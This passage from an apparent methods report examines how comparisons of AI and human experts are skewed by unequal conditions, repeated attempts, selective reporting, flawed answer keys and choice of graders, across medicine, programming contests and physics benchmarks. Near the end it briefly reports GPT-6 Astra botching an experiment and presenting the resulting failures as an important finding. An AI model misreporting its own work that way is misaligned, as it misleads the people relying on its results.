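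The top-1 lead depends more on who does the matching. When a language model did the matching in place of the specialists, the lead was no longer significant at top-1 (P = 0.14), but it was significant from top-4 onwards. The ablation with the physicians' transcripts also used this automatic matching, so it explains AMIE's advantage on longer lists better than its advantage in first choices.

The same referee pointed out that few patients in primary care need a list of ten diagnoses. A physician who stops after naming four likely causes may be showing good judgement, since every extra possibility can lead to another test, but top-10 accuracy does not reward this.

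### AMIE in a real clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE at a primary care practice in Boston. One hundred patients with urgent but not emergency appointments chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand, and 98 of them then saw a clinician. Eight weeks later, a panel decided each patient's final diagnosis from their records. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included it in 88 of the 98 cases (90%) and ranked it first in 55 (56%).

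Physicians then rated the lists and plans from AMIE and the clinicians without being told which were which. Brodeur and colleagues had cut the two lists for each patient to the same length, partly because AMIE's longer lists would have revealed their source. The raters still guessed the source correctly in 59% of cases.

There was no significant difference between the AI and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses (P = 0.6), or in how appropriate (P = 0.1) or safe (P = 1.0) their plans were. The clinicians' plans were more practical (P = 0.003) and more cost-effective (P = 0.004). With only 98 patients, the study could easily have missed a small difference in diagnosis, so the diagnoses are better described as "similar" than "equal".

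Brodeur and colleagues set out to test each side in its most natural form, with a chat for AMIE and a real appointment for the clinician. AMIE's lead disappeared when physicians got their normal interface back, but the interface may not be the reason, because many other things also changed between the two studies.

| Condition | 2025 study | 2026 study | Side the change favours |
|---|---|---|---|
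| Human side's interface | Text chat | Appointment in person or by telehealth | Clinicians |
| Physical examination | Impossible | Possible at in-person visits | Clinicians |
| Medical records | Not part of the test | Available to clinicians but not to AMIE | Clinicians |
| AMIE's conversation | Hidden from physicians | Transcript and summary sent to clinicians before the visit | Clinicians |
| Model underlying AMIE | PaLM 2, with extra medical training | Gemini 2.5, without it | Probably AMIE |
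| People on the human side | Board-certified primary care physicians | Senior physicians, trainee physicians and nurse practitioners | Probably AMIE |
| Source of the human diagnoses | A form that asked for three to ten | Notes in the patient's chart | Unclear |
| Patients | Actors | Real patients | Unclear |

The transcript matters most for interpreting the tie because it contained AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. A clinician who adopted that list would have matched AMIE exactly. In 16 of the 60 surveys clinicians returned about their visits, they said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. In the visits covered by the other 44, they could have used AMIE's work, so the human side of the comparison is partly a team of human and AI.

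Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the extra information gave the clinicians an advantage, and suggest that it also helps explain the difference in practicality and cost. Without an examination or records, AMIE had to consider more possibilities, and ruling them out takes more tests. AMIE might write cheaper plans if it had the same information. But a hospital that intends to use AMIE without access to records would face the same disadvantage, so the result should reflect it.

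To find out how much the interface matters, researchers would have to change only the interface. They could have the same physicians see some actors by text chat and others by video, assigned at random, with the same cases and no transcript from AMIE. The difference between the physicians' two scores would show how much text chat lowers their performance. A separate trial could withhold AMIE's transcript from a random half of the clinicians to measure how much seeing it helps.

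### The laboratory effect

Even with familiar tools, professionals may behave differently when they know they are taking part in a test. Radiologists call this the laboratory effect and have studied it mainly with mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen for cancer.

In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms in a laboratory that they had already read at work, mixed with others that were new to them. On average, they had performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory (P = 0.035), and their individual results had been more alike (P < 0.01). Comparing an AI system with the laboratory readings would therefore understate both how well radiologists perform at work and how consistent they are with one another.

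One likely cause is that a mistake in a test harms nobody. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five radiologists read 200 cases and could recall as many women as they liked for further examination. They recalled between 18.5% and 34.0%, while the rate for first screenings in Australian practice is about 10%. They knew that no patient would be called back, and they may have expected the set to contain unusually many cancers. They also lacked the patients' histories and earlier mammograms, which may have made them more cautious.

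A radiologist who recalls more women moves along the ROC curve to higher sensitivity and lower specificity. If radiologists recalled a quarter of healthy women because nothing was at stake, an AI system that recalled 10% of them would look much more specific. However, some of the extra recalls may have been correct. About seven women in 1,000 have cancer in ordinary screening, and a test set with more cancers should produce more recalls even if radiologists behave as they do at work.

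Other evidence suggests the opposite. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, had ten expert readers each reread 200 examinations from their own past work. Five read them twice, once in their usual clinic and once in a laboratory with similar equipment. The other five read them only in the laboratory, without the women's earlier mammograms. An overall measure of accuracy was higher in the tests than in the original clinical readings, apparently because the readers detected more cancers, although the change in sensitivity was not significant.

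Soh and colleagues also measured how well test readings agreed with clinical ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.72 in the clinic and 0.73 in the laboratory when readers could see earlier mammograms, and 0.69 when they could not. When five other experts read the same set twice under identical conditions, agreement between their first and second readings was only 0.77. The test readings therefore matched the clinical ones almost as well as a repeated test would have.

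The higher accuracy in these tests may come from how Soh and colleagues chose the cases. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught at work and ten that the reader had missed, so clinical sensitivity in a complete set is about 50% by design. On a second reading, people will catch some cancers they first missed through bad luck or a moment's inattention, so sensitivity would probably rise even if being tested had no effect on the readers. The five other experts read one of these complete sets and detected 70% of the cancers.

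Soh and colleagues make a different criticism of earlier studies in which radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory. In the clinic, radiologists sometimes had computer-aided diagnosis, ultrasound or magnified images, which the researchers left out of the test. Missing information may therefore explain part of the apparent laboratory effect. *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* reports that most earlier studies found higher specificity when readers could see a woman's previous mammograms, and no change in sensitivity. A comparison that withholds them would make radiologists raise more false alarms than they do at work.

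Where radiologists read a test set may matter little. *Radiologist Self-training* covers 562 readings of test sets by 335 Australian radiologists, some at workshops and some at their workplaces, and found no significant overall difference between the two settings. The radiologists were not randomly assigned to a setting, and both groups knew they were taking a test, so the comparison does not measure the effect of testing itself.

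These results don't support a standard correction, such as adding five points to every laboratory score. Researchers who can obtain the original clinical decisions for their cases should report them next to the test readings. If the AI system beats the radiologists' test readings but not their clinical decisions, its lead may be due to the laboratory conditions. This comparison also needs care, because radiologists at work may have had information that the AI system did not.

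### Matching the conditions to the claim

Researchers should first describe the setting that their claim is about, and then give each side what it would have there.

Researchers can let people use reference tools while preventing them from looking up the test answers. They can use unpublished cases, provide an offline library, or allow searches and record them so that they can exclude any case whose answer someone found. If they also want to measure unaided ability, they can test people with and without the tools. Suppose physicians score 40% without references and 55% with them. An AI system that scores 50% beats only the unaided physicians, while one that scores 70% beats physicians in both conditions, so the conclusion no longer depends on whether they should have had references.

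Stating that there was no time limit is not enough, because people still hurry if they are paid by the case, have a long list to finish, or are fitting the study in after work. Researchers should pay for time and accuracy, record how long each answer took, and let a randomly chosen group work longer to see whether scores rise. The time allowed should match what the job permits, which may be 12 minutes for a routine appointment and several days for a case that is hard to diagnose. In engineering tasks, the time allowed can determine whether the people or the AI score higher.

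People should practise with an unfamiliar interface until their scores stop improving, on items that don't count towards the result. If researchers set a fixed number of practice sessions instead, they won't know whether it was enough. The people and the AI should also give answers in the same form. If the measure is top-5 accuracy, both should list exactly five diagnoses, and the researchers should report top-1 accuracy as well.

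Unequal conditions are appropriate when they reflect real use. A patient may be choosing between describing symptoms to a chatbot tonight and seeing a doctor next week. In a study of that choice, the doctor should be able to examine the patient and read the records, and the chatbot should not unless the real product could. Removing the examination to make the test equal would make the results less relevant to the patient's choice. But because the study compares the whole appointment with the chatbot, it can't show that the doctor reasons better. If the appointment produces better diagnoses, the examination may be the reason.

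The same principle can justify putting people at a disadvantage. Nori and colleagues see remote and under-resourced clinics as places where AI could improve diagnosis, and a generalist there may have no specialist to consult. A fair comparison for such a clinic would leave out the specialist but keep the textbook, the phone and whatever else the generalist has. It would also limit the AI system to tests the clinic can perform, because a system that relies on an MRI scan is of little use to a clinic without a scanner.

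## Giving each side the same number of attempts

A person in a study usually answers each question once, but an AI system can answer it a thousand times in an afternoon. Researchers can then report only the system's best answer, its best version or the runs that worked. Each of these choices raises the system's score without changing what it can do in a single try.

### Repeated attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

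pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A system that succeeds 30% of the time on one attempt reaches 51% with two attempts and 97% with ten. A person who succeeds half the time would beat the system if each had one attempt, but would lose if the system had two attempts and the person had one.

The formula applies to a single task, and putting a benchmark's average score into it usually gives too high a figure. Suppose a system succeeds 60% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. Its average for one attempt is 30%, but ten attempts bring it only to about 50%, because repetition doesn't help with tasks it can't do. The formula also works badly for people, who remember their first try, so researchers have to measure directly how much people gain from a second attempt.

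### The 2024 informatics olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for high-school students. Its six problems are worth 100 points each and are divided into subtasks. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask, so an extra submission can't lower their score.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how a system called o1-ioi did at the 2024 contest. The system wrote at least 10,000 programs for every problem. To choose 50 to submit, it ran them all on test inputs the model had written, grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, and ranked the groups. OpenAI also calculated what the system would have scored with other ways of submitting, and later tried a newer model, o3, on the same problems.

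| System and method | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, programs chosen at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, programs chosen by its ranking | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3, chosen from 1,024 programs | 50 | 395.64 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. With 50 submissions, the contestants' limit, o1-ioi was at the 49th percentile, and with 10,000 it would just have won gold. Submitting everything scored 206 points more than choosing submissions at random. Choosing them by the system's ranking gained only 57 of those points, so the ranking missed many of the good programs the system had written. A claim that o1-ioi performed like a gold medallist would have depended on giving it 200 times as many submissions as the students had.

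The result for o3 doesn't have this problem, because o3 passed the gold threshold within the limit. It still wrote far more programs than any student could, and a simple rule selected the 50 on which it had spent the most computation for submission.

### Contests in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI entered the 2025 olympiad with an ensemble, a group of models that together produce one answer. The ensemble had the same five-hour limit and 50-submission cap as the 330 contestants and ranked sixth against them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*.

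In August 2026 an AI system called Ultra-CC outscored every student at the informatics Olympiad. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is based on an NVIDIA model and scored 535.4 out of 600. The best of the nearly 400 students scored 498.27, as People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) also reports. Ultra-CC was an unofficial entry, but it ran during the contest, before the problems were public. Like the students, it had two five-hour sessions and 50 submissions per problem. It had no internet access.

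The system submitted programs in five rounds of ten. In each of the first four rounds, it wrote 200 programs per problem, submitted ten that were as different as possible, and used their scores to guide the next round. In the last round it wrote 1,000, for a total of 1,800 programs per problem. It ran on as many as 760 graphics processors at once. Ficek and colleagues therefore describe the comparison as having equal time and submission limits but not equal resources.

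Much of the score comes from repeated attempts. On the 2025 problems, where gold required 438.3 points, a general version of Ultra-CC averaged 304 points with one program per problem, 344 after the first ten submissions and 502 after all 50. Students also submit a program, look at the score and try again, so it would be unfair to compare the 304-point average with a student's final result. The number of programs written can matter as much as the number submitted. On the same problems, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a score of 439.28, about one point above the gold threshold, within 2,000 generated programs and 507.66 within 5,000.

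Ultra-CC scored 535.4 in the team's only live run, so the score was not the best of many tries. Five later runs with the general method averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The lowest score would have been just below the top student's, so a win was likely but not certain.

Some contests penalize extra attempts. At the ICPC World Finals, a contest for university teams, each wrong submission to a problem that the team later solves adds 20 minutes to its total time. In 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), says that its first answer was correct on 11 of them and that the hardest took nine submissions. The eight wrong ones would have added 160 minutes, but the system would still have finished ahead of the best human team, which solved 11, because time only breaks ties between teams that solve the same number of problems.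 With a single submission per problem, the system would have solved 11, the same number as that team. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that its system solved ten, enough for second place among the university teams.

Unlike the olympiad, whose contestants are students, the AtCoder World Tour Finals bring together the world's best competitive programmers. In July 2026 an OpenAI system solved all five problems there and scored 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the best person, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. The match was an exhibition at an event OpenAI sponsored, and the system had no internet access. The system failed several times on the two hardest problems before solving them. These retries don't explain its whole lead, because it also fairly quickly solved a third problem, which no finalist solved.

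Contestants in mathematics competitions write proofs and can't test them on an automatic judge before submitting. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu got perfect scores on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, as did only seven of the 666 contestants. The companies received the problems after the students' exam and had to send solutions to the organisers by a deadline, without human help. The investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to four other leading models, and all four scored 42 out of 42, so reporting only the best model could not have inflated the result.

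### Choosing the best model after seeing the scores

The highest of several scores usually includes some luck. Suppose ten models would each get 50% right on an endless supply of questions. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error of each score, which is the typical size of its random error, is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. One model might get 46% and another 56% by chance. If the ten scores are independent and roughly normal, the highest is on average 1.54 standard errors, or 7.7 points, above the true value. The top-scoring model is therefore expected to get 57.7%, although it is no better than the rest. With two models the expected excess is 2.8 points, and with 100 it is 12.5.

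The same thing happens when researchers try ten prompts, or when a team enters many versions of its system on a forecasting leaderboard.

The excess is smaller in practice because the models normally answer the same questions. A set that happens to be easy raises all ten scores together, so this shared luck doesn't make any one model stand out. If the random errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the expected excess is 7.7 × √(1 − ρ) points, which is 5.4 points when ρ is 0.5 and 2.4 points when ρ is 0.9. The shared luck still adds error to the scores, but it is as likely to lower them as to raise them.

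In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can build AI agents for business tasks such as checking invoices. They ran each model with and without a stage in which it tries to improve its agent, and their main table shows some models only in the setting where they scored higher. Claude Opus 4.8 is listed at 39.9%, but it scored 34.9% in the other setting. They found no detectable effect of the setting on this model's scores, so the higher figure may well be partly luck.

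Choosing the best score can also favour people. In Microsoft's diagnosis study, the best of the 21 physicians got 41% of cases right and the average was 20%. If all 21 had been equally skilled and had each seen 36 cases, the best would still have scored about 33% by luck.

### Counting only the runs that worked

Suppose a model produces usable output in half of its runs and scores 60% in those. Its average over all runs is 30% if failed runs count as zero, but researchers who leave out the failures will report 60%.

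Srivastava and colleagues compare each human attempt with the average of three "successful" builds by Opus 4.8. Counting only successful builds did not inflate the model's average, because none of its 42 builds in their system failed. A table that scores failed builds as zero gives the same averages. The rule could have mattered a great deal with a weaker model such as GPT-OSS-120B, which had nothing to submit in 17 of its builds.

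The choice of which human attempt to count made more difference. Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours, and could use a coding assistant that ran on Opus 4.8 itself. The better human attempts at each task averaged 66%, the weaker ones 49% and all attempts 58%, while the model averaged 54%. Srivastava and colleagues write that their agent trails the stronger human attempt on most tasks. This compares the better of two human results with an average for AI, which favours people. The model beat the average human attempt on three tasks and fell behind it on four.

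Their headline measure uses the lowest score among three builds for each test case. Opus 4.8 gets 34.9% on this measure in the setting where it averaged 54%. The measure is sensible for a customer who needs every build to work. But comparing the 34.9% with the human average of 58% would make the model look about 19 points worse than comparing averages does.

A study also needs a rule for when to repeat a run. When OpenAI tested its models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, it repeated any run that hit a system failure, such as a hang in the isolated environment where the code runs. That is fair if the equipment broke. But a model's own faulty code can also cause a hang, and then the run should count as a failure. Repeating it would inflate the model's score, just as leaving out people who gave up inflates the human score.

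### When repetition is a real advantage

Defenders of many attempts can reply that cheap repetition is part of what makes AI useful. A company with a complete set of tests for a program can discard nine failed versions and keep the tenth. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, getting a working program takes an average of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, attempts and costs about $6.70 at $2 an attempt. The 97% success rate for ten attempts then describes what the company will get, and an evaluation that allows only one attempt would understate it.

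This argument is right when a checker is available at the time of use, the checker rarely accepts a wrong answer, and failed attempts do little harm. The second condition is stricter for harder tasks. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and a checker accepts every correct answer and a share f of the wrong ones. The first answer it accepts is then correct with probability p/(p + (1 − p)f). With p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, this is 81%, and allowing more attempts can't raise it. On a harder task with p = 0.01, the first answer accepted by the same checker would be correct only 9% of the time, because wrong answers far outnumber correct ones.

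Programming contests come close to meeting all three conditions, since the judge runs each submission on hidden tests and a wrong one carries little or no penalty. Most jobs have no such judge. In *AppSci-Bench*, models wrote their own tests, typically with about eight cases, and kept a new version of their agent only if it scored higher on them. Over 13 builds by Opus 4.8, scores on these tests rose by an average of 16.9 points, while scores on the benchmark's hidden tests rose by 3.2. The models' own tests were often too easy to show which version was better.

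Researchers can avoid needing a checker by combining several runs into one answer, as Microsoft did with MAI-DxO, but the extra runs still count as attempts.

If a checker exists, both sides should be able to use it, as Ultra-CC and the students could.

### Rules for attempts and selection

Before seeing any test scores, researchers should fix the number of attempts each side gets, the method each side uses to choose its final answer, and the kinds of failure that allow a rerun. IOAI's *AI Model Track*, the section for AI systems at an olympiad in artificial intelligence, allows up to 50 attempts per task in two six-hour sessions and no human involvement after the start.

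Researchers should choose the model and its settings on one set of questions and test the choice on another. OpenAI tuned o1-ioi's ranking on problems from earlier olympiads, and Ficek and colleagues finalized their method using the 2025 problems before running it on the 2026 problems. In the example with ten equal models, the winner would average 50% on new questions, and the 7.7-point excess would disappear. Researchers who have only 100 questions can choose on 50 and test on the other 50, although the standard error then rises from 5 to about 7 points. A claim about the best human likewise requires one set of questions to identify the person and another to measure their performance.

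Researchers should count failed runs as zero unless the rerun rule covers them, and compare averages with averages. If the AI system had many attempts, they should report its score after one attempt, its score after as many attempts as people were allowed, and its final score.

Researchers should also report how many answers the AI generated and how many were submitted, along with the computing time and the price. For people, they should report the number of attempts, the hours worked and the pay. An employer can then work out the cost of each correct answer from either side, including the cost of checking the wrong ones.

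## Choosing the test cases, the answer key and the graders

A score also depends on which cases researchers put in the test, which answers they count as correct, and who does the grading. All three affect the claim, widely circulated in 2026, that an AI model scored 89% on decisions about patient care while physicians scored 34%.

### Six experiments on clinical reasoning

The figures come from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, a 2026 article in *Science*. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave OpenAI's late-2024 o1 models six kinds of clinical task. The study is separate from the clinic trial of AMIE by Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues.

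| Task | Cases | Measure | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose difficult published cases | 143 | Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list | 78.3% | Less accurate than AI on the 101 cases with human results |
| Write up the reasoning in simulated cases | 20, at four stages each | Write-ups with a perfect score | 98% | 35% (senior), 22% (trainees) |
| Manage patients | 5 | Median share of the available points | 89% | 34%, or 41% with GPT-4 |
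| Diagnose unpublished cases | 6 | Median share of the available points | 97% | 74%, or 76% with GPT-4 |
| Estimate the probability of disease | 5 | Closeness to reference values | Similar to GPT-4 | More scattered than AI |
| Suggest diagnoses for emergency patients | 76 | Exact or very close diagnosis on a list of up to five | 67.1% at triage | 55.3% and 50.0% at triage |

Only the emergency experiment tested physicians and AI in the same study. For the other five, the human results come from earlier publications.

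The 34% is the score for physicians who could use the internet and medical reference works. The 55-point gap is the difference between two medians. Brodeur and colleagues estimate a gap of 48.4 points (95% interval 38.3 to 58.5) using a statistical model that accounts for differences between cases and for people who answered several of them.

The paper describes its baseline as "hundreds of physicians", but the precision of the comparison also depends on the number of cases, which was small. On the six unpublished cases, the model's estimated lead over physicians with their usual resources was 20.2 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 40.9. More cases would have narrowed that interval, while more physicians probably would not have narrowed it much.

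### Marking schemes that only add points

*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), a critique that also appeared as an online letter at *Science*, objects to the marking scheme for the management cases. One question offers 19 points, spread over 22 items, for investigating a patient's unexplained weight loss, and deducts none for unnecessary or wrong tests. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, the same as screening for food insecurity. The critic notes one exception, a question on antibiotics that gives zero for clinically wrong choices.

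A scoring scheme that rewards useful steps but doesn't penalise needless ones favours long answers. Suppose it awards one point for each of 20 useful steps. A physician lists eight useful steps and scores 40%. An AI system lists 40 steps, 16 useful and 24 needless, and scores 80%. If each needless step lost half a point, the system would have 16 − 12 = 4 points, or 20%, and the physician would win. The system keeps its lead only if the penalty is below a third of a point. Whether a penalty of that size is harsh depends on the step, since a needless blood test does less harm than a needless biopsy.

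The critic gives an example from the published cases, in which graders also scored the model's plans for further tests. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and consultations with four specialists. The graders rated the plan "helpful", one step below the top mark.

The additive scheme probably doesn't explain most of the gap in the management cases. GPT-4 working alone scored 42% under the same scheme, only eight points above physicians with their usual resources. Language models tend to write at length, so if length were enough to earn the newer model's 89%, GPT-4 should have scored much closer to that. The newer model may still have written much longer answers than GPT-4, and comparing the lengths of their answers would help settle this.

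The second objection concerns the historical comparators. Two physicians graded the model's answers, but other people had graded the human and GPT-4 answers for an earlier study. The new graders saw only AI answers, so they could hardly have been blind to the source. If they were more generous than the earlier graders, the model's lead over physicians and GPT-4 would be too large. However, the critic goes too far in saying that the physicians were scored on different cases. The earlier study used the same five cases for the management task, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap there.

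Brodeur and colleagues do not appear to have published a formal reply. They already conceded part of the criticism in their article, where they warned that tidy cases written for teaching may overstate how AI performs on messy records. They had also become more cautious by the time the article appeared in Science. An earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment", and the Science version drops the word "superhuman".

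The model very likely did outscore the physicians on this marking scheme, because a difference in graders would have to be enormous to produce a 48-point gap. Nobody knows how much better its plans would have been for patients. Researchers could find out at modest cost by mixing the physicians' old answers with the model's, hiding who wrote each one, and having new graders mark them all with a penalty for harmful or wasteful steps.

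The critic also argues that the model's lead is small or absent wherever the measure rewards focused judgement. The simulated cases give this some support. In those cases the model was far ahead on written reasoning but not significantly better at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, though the second result is based on only 16 to 18 answers per group. The critic's other main example is the set of unpublished cases, but the model's estimated lead there was 20 points, which is not small, even though it was not statistically significant.

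### The emergency patients

The emergency experiment is the strongest of the six. Brodeur and colleagues took the records of 76 patients at a Boston hospital and had o1 and two senior physicians suggest up to five diagnoses at three stages of each visit.

| Information available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, when a nurse first assesses the patient | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
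| After the emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 had a good diagnosis on its list for 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the physicians. By admission, it led the better physician by only two patients. The critic concludes that the AI's advantage shrinks as information accumulates. But Brodeur and colleagues explain in the earlier version that the later records included the treating doctors' own assessments. The gap may therefore have narrowed because both o1 and the physicians scored well at admission partly by reading those doctors' diagnoses.

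Two other physicians graded the lists without being told which were human. Software had expanded the abbreviations and put every list into the same format. One grader could not tell the source of 83.6% of the lists, guessed correctly on 15.2% and guessed wrongly on only about 1%, so that grader seems to have recognised roughly one list in seven. The other could not tell in 94.4% of cases and was right in 3.1%. The blinding was good, though not perfect, and favouritism is therefore an unlikely explanation for the lead at triage.

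The same two graders had also decided each patient's final diagnosis from the full record. Independent graders would have been better, but the source of each list was hidden from them, so it's hard to see how this would favour AI. The lists could also differ in length, because five diagnoses was only a maximum. AMIE's longer lists raised the same problem. Comparing only first choices would have avoided it.

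The AI's lead at triage therefore largely holds up against the critique, but it applies only narrowly. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, praised the paper but objected to a press release that said AI had beaten doctors in "emergency room decisions". The task was to offer a second opinion from written records. Both physicians were specialists in internal medicine, and two are too few to represent the profession.

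### Cases that are missing from the test

All the emergency patients were ill enough for the hospital to admit them, and the published cases end in a diagnosis. Like Microsoft's diagnosis study, these tests therefore can't show how often a system diagnoses disease in healthy people.

Suppose a system names the right disease in 90% of ill patients but diagnoses a disease in half of healthy ones. A physician names the right disease in 80% of ill patients and diagnoses a disease in 5% of healthy ones. The system scores ten percentage points higher in a test that contains only ill patients, but in a clinic with 100 ill patients and 900 healthy ones, it is correct for 540 people and the physician for 935.

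Famous cases may also be in the model's training data. To check for this, Brodeur and colleagues compared the model's accuracy on published cases from before and after its training data ended. Accuracy was 79.8% on the earlier cases and 73.5% on the later ones, and the difference was not significant (P = 0.59). Judging from these percentages, though, there were only 34 later cases, so the margin of error on the difference is about 17 percentage points either way. The model could still have benefited considerably from memorised cases. The six unpublished cases guard against this better because nobody has ever released them.

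Selection can also work against AI, as it does when researchers keep only the questions that current models get wrong.

### Errors in the answer key

An answer key can contain errors that an AI system has learned to reproduce. Suppose a hospital's records label every X-ray with a chest drain as a collapsed lung, even when the lung has already re-expanded. A system trained on those records learns to do the same, while an expert who looks at the lung disagrees with the wrong labels. If 10% of the answers in a test's key are wrong for this reason, an expert who reads every X-ray correctly scores 90%, and a system that reproduces the errors can score higher.

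| | Expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on items with sound keys | 95% | 85% |
| Share of wrong keys reproduced | 0% | 90% |
| Points from sound items (90% of the test) | 85.5 | 76.5 |
| Points from items with wrong keys (10% of the test) | 0 | 9.0 |
| Reported score | 85.5% | 85.5% |

The expert and the system get the same score on the test, although the expert is ten points more accurate on the sound items. A system that matched the expert's 95% on those items would score 94.5% overall and appear nine points better. An expert who never made a mistake could not score above 90%. SuperGLUE's disputed labels may have had a similar but milder effect.

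Mistakes in the answer key make AI look worse when the AI doesn't share them. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions, from specialists. They first marked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrong on several problems besides the one it finally failed. When they consulted the specialists, the errors in those cases turned out to be in the human solutions. Once the specialists had corrected them, all of the model's answers to those problems were right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Each uncorrected solution would have lowered its score by two percentage points.

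No people took this test under the same conditions. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the model now calculates as well as world experts, and a score of 98% is strong evidence for that. The specialists' mistakes also support this conclusion, because the specialists had chosen the problems themselves, in their own fields, and presumably had no deadline.

The same kind of error has affected widely used tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked questions from six physics benchmarks. On the three that draw on existing exercises and exams, they examined 152 apparent failures by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and attributed four to the model. The rest came from faulty questions, answer keys or automatic graders. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the grader gave no credit even though this equals the official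 answer, √6P/18. After the corrections, the model's score on the benchmark containing this question rose from 26.5% to 90.2%, and it moved from last of three models to first.

The way researchers look for errors can introduce a new bias. On four of the benchmarks, including these three, Ansari and colleagues checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. On the fourth, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the model's score rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of 116. That is about 96 correct answers before the audit and 91 after it, so the whole rise comes from removing questions. Removing them is right if they are faulty, but this method would miss wrong keys that the model happened to match, and those would still count in its favour. There is better evidence that the low scores were misleading from a different benchmark, where the physicists repaired 29 of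 50 questions and removed only one, and the score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

In the X-ray example, auditing only the AI's failures would find just one in ten of the wrong keys. The expert's score would rise from 85.5% to 86.4%, still far below 95%. Auditing the expert's failures as well would find all of the wrong keys.

### Lay and expert judges

Some work has no answer key, so the result depends on whose opinion the researchers collect. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested this with fiction in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). Several AI models and writers with graduate training wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. Creative-writing experts and lay readers compared pairs of passages without knowing who had written them.

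When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where a value below 1 favours people. Lay readers were divided. If only lay readers had judged the texts, AI could have appeared about as good as trained writers.

After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages, with an odds ratio of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. Lay readers' preferences also shifted toward the AI passages. Using expert judges therefore doesn't guarantee a human win, and undiscerning readers can't explain the AI's lead in this condition. The test covered short imitations of an existing style, which is a much narrower task than writing a novel.

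Which judges to use depends on the claim. A publisher who wants to know what most customers will enjoy needs lay readers. Lay ratings are much weaker evidence of literary skill, or of whether convincing medical advice is correct.

### Grading real work by hand

Automatic grading restricts a test to work that a computer can mark. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work and had people grade the results. The tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards they would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

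The best models in October scored 65%, and Hong and colleagues say that all of those tasks would have been rejected or sent back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a text budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. This mistake could easily have gone unnoticed under a marking scheme that gave points for running the experiment and writing up a result.

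In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmark results. But when their work was graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees. The tasks all came from Epoch, a small organisation, so part of the 17-point gap may be due to luck or Epoch's particular taste. Even so, the tie on benchmarks was clearly a poor guide to which model would do better work there.

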